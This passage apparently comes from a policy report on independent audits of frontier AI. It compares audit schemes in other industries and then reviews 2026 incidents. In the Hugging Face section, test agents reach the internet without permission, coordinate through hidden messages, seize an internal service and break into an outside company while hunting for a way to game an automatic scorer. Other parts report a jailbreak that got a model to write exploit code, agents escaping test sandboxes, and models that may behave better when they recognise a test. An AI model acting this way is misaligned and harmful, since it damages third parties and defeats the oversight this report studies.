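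UK AISI has had a calmer year, but it also depends on politicians' goodwill. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, the institute's parent department, and members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. Computer Weekly reported that one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months.

UK AISI's accountability to Parliament has been imperfect too. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work, and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. This is a much smaller failing than a ban on publication, but it matters because UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private, and a parliamentary committee is one of the few outside bodies that can ask about it.

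## Evidence from audit rules already in force, in AI and in other industries

Most of the debate over who should choose, pay and supervise AI auditors rests on reasoning about incentives. Governments have required audits in other fields for years, and the evidence from some of those rules includes compliance counts, court cases and a randomised trial. None of those rules covered a frontier model, so each case is useful only as far as its products, auditors and standards resemble those in AI.

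### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Since 5 July 2023 the law has required employers to get an independent bias audit of any automated employment decision tool, meaning software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for a job or promotion. The audit must be less than a year old. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

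The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so its "audit" is closer to a published evaluation. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might lose a discrimination case.

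Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they reach these numbers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let them decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary mentions this.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, each less than 5 percent of the total.

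The other 95 percent may not have broken the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has one it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which is true.

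Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had an incentive to decide that the law did not cover its tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had much the same difficulty. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed its first two years of enforcement and published the findings in December 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to report a problem went to the wrong place. Among 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate.

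The gap is too large to attribute to a few borderline cases, even though those 17 instances are not proven violations. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those are the employers it most needed to find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

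The clearest lesson for AI is that an audit requirement is weak if a company can decide privately that it does not apply. Officials can check a threshold based on training computation, so it leaves less room for this than a phrase like "substantially assists". Regulators of frontier models also have far fewer companies to watch. They could ask every leading developer each month whether it has a new model above the threshold, which New York could not do with its employers. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to monitor, since outsiders may not know they exist.

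Audits under Local Law 144 involve much simpler arithmetic than tests of hacking ability, but auditors still have no settled method for them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits conducted under the law and reported problems with its metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. Their company sells software for these audits, so it knows the problems well but also benefits from demand for better tools.

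### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

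Few people trusted the audit results. A factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

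- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

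Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at some of the factories under the old rules, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old rules had reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59 percent above it. Many of the false readings were only slightly below the limit, where they would look plausible.

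| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in that range according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because factories discharged less pollution into water. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduced the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

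The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Honest audits mattered because a bad result could be very expensive for a factory. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study.

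This trial is the strongest causal evidence available on who should choose and pay auditors. In most industries, companies that accept a stricter auditor may already be cleaner or more honest than the rest, so a simple comparison proves little. But Gujarat's factories did not choose which rules they got. Some audit firms also worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new ones. This shows that the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The researchers measured pollution separately, so they could follow the effect from the auditor's report to the factory's behaviour.

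The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They argue that the changes support one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and repeat checks alone would still let lenient auditors win more customers.

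The new rules also did not increase the share of factories that submitted audits. Each year, about 30 percent of the factories under the new rules submitted none, close to the rate under the old rules. Some disputed that the requirement applied to them, much as employers in New York could.

Gujarat's old system resembled the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, which let developers hire their own auditors. Gujarat's limits on repeat appointments and its threat of decertification did not stop false reporting, so the bill's ban on fees that depend on the result would probably not be enough by itself.

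An unusually low price for an audit is also a useful warning sign. If a thorough evaluation of a frontier model costs roughly $390,000, a regulator should be suspicious of an auditor who offers one for $50,000.

Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and a developer may have fair objections to some of them. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test a fund that the audited industry pays into.

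Repeat checks would be easier in AI in one way. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, and a second team can test it weeks later. But two honest teams can get very different scores if they use different harnesses, whereas Gujarat's auditors and checkers used the same standard procedures. Linking auditors' pay to agreement with the repeat check would be fair only after somebody had fixed the test conditions.

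### Volkswagen and the official test

Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Over several years, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment as they drove. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

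An AI model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Measuring the same product in ordinary use worked for cars, and the European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory ones. Auditors of AI could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers. This would be harder than checking a Volkswagen, which anybody could rent and drive, because the developer holds most records of a model's use and many contain private conversations. The Volkswagen investigators also had a legal limit for one kind of gas, which they could measure both in the laboratory and on the road, but no comparable limit exists for deception by an AI model. The developer may also have updated the model by the time anyone has collected enough records.

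### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, this delegated work came to include MCAS, a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail much further. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about MCAS when those officials were deciding training requirements. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

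Delegation was reasonable in itself, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA had delegated for decades. AI regulators have the same reason to rely on developers. But a regulator may approve an early version and never properly examine a late change, a problem that is much more common with AI models than with aircraft. An approval should therefore name the exact version it covers, and the developer should have to report significant changes. Even then, AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had detailed technical standards and could keep an aircraft out of service until it was satisfied. Without such standards, a regulator would depend on the company both to do the checking and to explain what counts as a good result.

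### What made verification work in security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares American rules that require companies to protect dangerous materials, infrastructure or sensitive data. The rules cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. It concludes that a working system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure.

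This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because it rests on a comparison of cases. Little public data exists on how secure the covered companies are, so Mitch and colleagues could not tell which rules produce the best security, but they identified several ways verification failed.

Audits have found security gaps at organisations that had been allowed to certify themselves. The US health department at first relied mostly on health care organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When it audited a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication. The department now requires many contractors to undergo an independent assessment.

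Independent checks also need enough people. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were only 60, or roughly one for every 17,000 organisations. AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch, but each audit takes far more work, so even a team that is large relative to the number of companies could be too small.

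A check can also be independent and well staffed but technically poor. Companies that handle payment cards must have their networks scanned for weaknesses. Researchers found that some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious unresolved problems received certificates. An AI audit with a poor test harness could give the same false reassurance.

Legal authority also made a difference. The electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules. The White House accord is still voluntary. Legal authority can also lapse. The law behind the security rules for chemical facilities expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce them.

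Most of these regulators seldom impose the harshest penalties. They usually give a company a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them, and keep fines or the loss of a licence or contract in reserve. This approach would suit AI because developers can often repair a safeguard within days, but somebody would have to test the repair.

The standard itself is the hardest part to transfer. Some security rules prescribe exact measures, such as how to control access to a network. These are easy to check, but they can become outdated or encourage superficial compliance. Other rules set a goal and let the company decide how to reach it. The chemical rules took this approach, with 18 goals such as preventing theft, and officials reviewed each facility's plan. But the government went more than a decade without updating the rules' cybersecurity guidance, and some facilities found it no longer relevant.

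For AI, goals written in words, like those in the EU's AI Act, are probably the better choice while testing methods are still changing. But judging whether a developer has met such a goal takes more expertise than checking a score against a pass mark. Exact requirements could still cover the parts that change slowly, such as keeping a copy of every tested model and recording the harness.

Automated checks can help detect problems caused by changes between audits. Cloud providers that serve the federal government undergo regular scans as well as periodic audits by outside assessors. An AI developer could similarly rerun a set of tests after every update and send the results to its auditor. These tests would catch known faults that returned, but would be much less likely to reveal a new ability that nobody had thought to test for.

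The cloud programme struggled to keep up with the number of providers seeking authorisation, so some federal agencies used services it had not yet certified.

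## What the releases and incidents of 2026 showed about outside checks

Frontier AI now has its own cases to compare with those from hiring software, factories and aircraft. In the summer of 2026 the US government made one developer suspend its best models and asked another to hold a model back. Test results seem to have had little influence on these decisions. That same summer, AI agents under test broke into real computer systems. Outside evaluators had documented similar misbehaviour before the worst incident, but none of them was in a position to prevent it.

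### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. That Friday, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off access for all users because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

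Amazon had found the problem that led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic objected at once that this was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

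Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it made the right comparison, and a government tester with Amazon's report could probably have made it within days. Officials may have worried more about the next bypass than this one, since somebody had got around the safeguards so soon.

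CAISI's tests appear to have had little influence on the order. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days up to the government's decision, or 19 up to the return of service, and news reports use both figures.

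Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. None of these terms requires a model to reach a particular score. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

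An outside finding had substantially changed a release within days, but no published standard specified what consequence such a finding should have. Export control was also a poor fit for the problem, because it restricts users by nationality and a jailbreak is as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Officials should be wary of a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but even an imperfect one would have given both sides something specific to argue about.

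Anthropic also promised the government early access to both its models and its safeguards, and said it would share later fixes for independent testing. UK AISI did not have a proper chance to test such fixes for GPT-5.5.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

In the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities and does not mention a particular test result. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The model was on general sale by late August.

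The dispute was therefore mostly about who could have the model rather than how dangerous it was. Officials were also clearing partners before finishing the framework under Executive Order 14409, so they had at most a draft of the benchmark threshold meant to guide them.

The framework was in place by the time OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, but nobody has published what the American reviewers found or whether it changed the release. UK AISI's tests of the same model are much better documented, and they show that Astra attempted simulated attacks nobody had asked for. It is not publicly known whether the American reviewers saw the same behavior or considered it a problem.

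### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards turned off. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident gives most of the dates:

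| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
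| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads to a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |
| 29 July | Outside investigators arrive |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

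Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack conducted from start to finish by autonomous AI agents, but does not identify their owner. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

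OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. More than three weeks passed between the alarm of 27 June and the discovery, and the company now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company was judging its own system and already knew what to look for.

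Pre-deployment evaluation would probably not have helped, because nobody planned to deploy the main model. But METR, an outside evaluator, had already found related behaviour, including an unusual amount of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its May report on internal models at four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The warning was accurate and came about two months before the incident, but OpenAI still did not contain its tests well enough, and METR had no power to make it do so.

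### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, to study how the agents behaved. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

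Wijk and colleagues also concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early accounts had said that they wanted to steal answers to the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

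ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. These errors helped cause a real break-in, whereas errors in a benchmark usually only distort its scores, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who gives a capable agent a hacking test therefore has a safety reason to check that the tasks are possible.

The extra visits mattered because a report written after the two days OpenAI had planned would have missed much of what the team learned. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not grasp the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day there, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's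 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Even then, the team could not read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts made mistakes that took a while to notice, and they tended to accept the agents' own view of events. In one case an analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose, but that they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

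The arrangement partly met the standards of independence used for other auditors. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000, roughly the cost estimated earlier for an entire pre-deployment evaluation. OpenAI also chose the investigators, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

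The investigators' remit formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a single week. The remit excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its planned fixes. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so most of the timeline above rests on the company's word.

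Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said that the investigation covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks examining the attack on OpenAI's own systems would reveal more about how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing it. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

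METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anybody in. They say this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but might have received less help from staff. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to these investigators in some depth at a very busy time.

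### Other tests that went wrong, and what nobody can count

Tests also went wrong outside OpenAI's laboratory. Breaches occurred during tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor, so handing a dangerous test to a specialist firm does not by itself make it safe. In 122 UK AISI runs with live internet access, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised. In another case, an agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, was discovered only two months later.

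UK AISI's figures are useful because they include the number of runs. About 16 percent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, or fewer if some runs contained several. This figure comes from one institute's tasks and set-up, so it does not estimate how often agents misbehave when working for ordinary customers.

The Hugging Face figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, but they recruited and instructed one another, so they were not 700 independent failures.

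The public record also includes only the incidents that someone discloses. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face detected it and published an account five days before OpenAI did. If the agents had taken the same data from a small company with poor monitoring, the theft might never have become public. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, complained that he could not tell whether the incident was unprecedented, because reporting such events in the United States is still voluntary.

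A developer that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that does not, and may look worse as a result. The public record therefore shows that tests can fail badly and roughly how they fail, but not how often they fail or which company is safest. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This would help most if developers also recorded how many runs went normally.

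### Containing the tests

A hacking evaluation tests the most a capable model can do with its safeguards off, which makes it more dangerous than most ordinary use of the same model. In early experiments by OpenAI, running agents with the instructions and harness of the company's commercial coding product could cut their tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99 percent. An auditor who used those settings would have a safer test, but it would no longer measure the model's full ability.

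Auditors can leave monitoring on because it need not interfere with a model's work. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation.

Such precautions would be expensive for a small public evaluator. Keeping one person on watch at all hours, 168 hours a week, would take about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. At the salary and benefits in NIST's budget request, they would cost roughly $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's appropriation, excluding equipment. The earlier estimate of $390,000 for an evaluation did not include this cost.

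Leaving the riskiest tests to developers would not ensure that models stay contained, even though developers have the most money and know their models best. The worst known escape happened at one of the richest developers, in an environment it had designed to be isolated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem. Hosting every dangerous test would also give developers still more control over what auditors see.

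Cutting off the internet completely would make tests safer but less realistic. A simulated network shows whether a model can attack, but tests with a live connection, like UK AISI's, can reveal what it does when real systems are within reach. Evaluators could reserve live connections for models that have already behaved well in a sealed environment. This would not catch a model that recognises the sealed test and behaves better in it, but it would keep models that behave recklessly in the sealed test away from real targets.

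### When the developer stops the tests

Developers can also stop outside testing. In July, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and gave its reasons. In general, there is a good case for pausing when a company doubts that a test is contained, because the test could harm strangers who never agreed to take part, and an auditor's schedule doesn't justify that risk. A public evaluator with the same doubts should also stop.

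Doubts about containment tend to arise just when outsiders most need to know what a model will do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model involved. This was sensible security, and OpenAI says that its own researchers lost access too. But it also meant that Wijk and colleagues could not query the model they were investigating. They could read what it had done, but could not test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. In its call for independent inquiries, METR had asked for investigators to have that kind of access to the models involved.

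A halt in testing does not have to stop all audit work. Auditors can read transcripts, interview staff and examine a developer's monitoring records without running an agent, and they can put written questions to a model that has no tools. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides which checks continue and when the others resume. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company paused tests for good reasons or to avoid a bad result.

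## Measuring the speed of audits against the speed of development

Even an uninterrupted evaluation describes a model as it was when the testers received it. This matters more the faster models improve and the longer the results take to reach someone who can act on them. Several groups measure the speed of development, but nobody publishes a comparable series for audits. The dates of reviews, reports and laws are enough to build a rough one.

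### How fast models improve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially, so its doubling time is a convenient measure of the speed of development. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the series of models that begins with GPT-2 in 2019. Growth has been faster for models since 2023, with a doubling time of about 129 days (95 percent interval 104 to 158) in a later METR fit, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

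The latest measurement uses a new set of tasks, many of them much longer, that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

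UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on the institute's own hacking tasks. It estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was doubling every 4.2 months.

This pace has surprised professional forecasters. Early in 2026, one forecaster expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and put the chance of it exceeding 40 hours at one in five. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, and she revised her view in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. A working week is about 40 hours, so Astra is near the top of her original range, although METR measured Astra on different tasks.

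Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's figures.

Steady growth of 14 points a year on the index describes nearly the same progress as a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon every few months, though it sounds much slower. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen about five points with each doubling. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to one doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points to one every 3.7 months. The match is not independent confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR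 measured.

The index therefore gives little reason to think that progress is slower than METR's chart suggests, but it is evidence that public models have not recently begun to improve much faster.

According to Epoch AI, the leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. Each developer replaces its own best model roughly every six months, by Taylor's count, but the lead changes more often because several developers compete for it.

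### Faster inside one company, slower on real work

Anthropic's internal models seem to be improving faster than the public trend. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the company's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI helping with research.

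Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but this is weak evidence. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. The benchmark scores are better evidence of faster progress, though they don't show what caused it.

Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. Both could be partly right, since spending also covers staff and experiments.

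METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the published version "is missing too much".

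TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of development. The internal models made that argument much harder to sustain. A government that tests only released models could therefore miss a change in the speed of development until the resulting products appear.

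The best evidence for slower progress comes from AI companies' use of their own models. Naam calculates that the models' 80 percent horizon, the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time, is about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

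Such a gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The people METR times also start without that background, so they probably take longer than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

But OpenAI's data do not show slow progress at every level of reliability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents finished research tasks on their own:

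| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could finish in about a quarter of cases therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could explain part of the change.

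Models' ability to occasionally finish long tasks may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. Naam's 80 percent horizon is more useful for a company that wants to replace human work. For hacking, horizons at lower success rates matter more, since an attacker can often try again.

### How old an audit is when somebody uses it

Suppose the horizon of the best models doubles every D months and a test result is L months old. The horizon has then grown by a factor of

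S = 2^(L/D)

S is the staleness factor, and a value of 1 would mean that nothing had changed. If the horizon doubles every four months, a four-month-old result describes models with half the current horizon, and an eight-month-old result describes models with a quarter of it.

The formula gives about the right answer for 2026. METR's file lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the formula predicts 12 × 2^(7/4), or about 40 hours, for OpenAI's Astra, released seven months later. This matches the reported working week, but partly by luck, because METR had changed its tasks and "about a week" is imprecise.

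The delays in the table below come from the procedures and cases described in earlier sections, except for METR's estimate of its own working time. Some of the processes are unfinished, so their delays are minimums.

| Step | Delay | S if D is 4 months | S if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon evaluation, at the upper end of its usual minimum | 2 weeks | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 1 month | 1.19 | 1.10 |
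| METR's study at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.55 | 1.28 |
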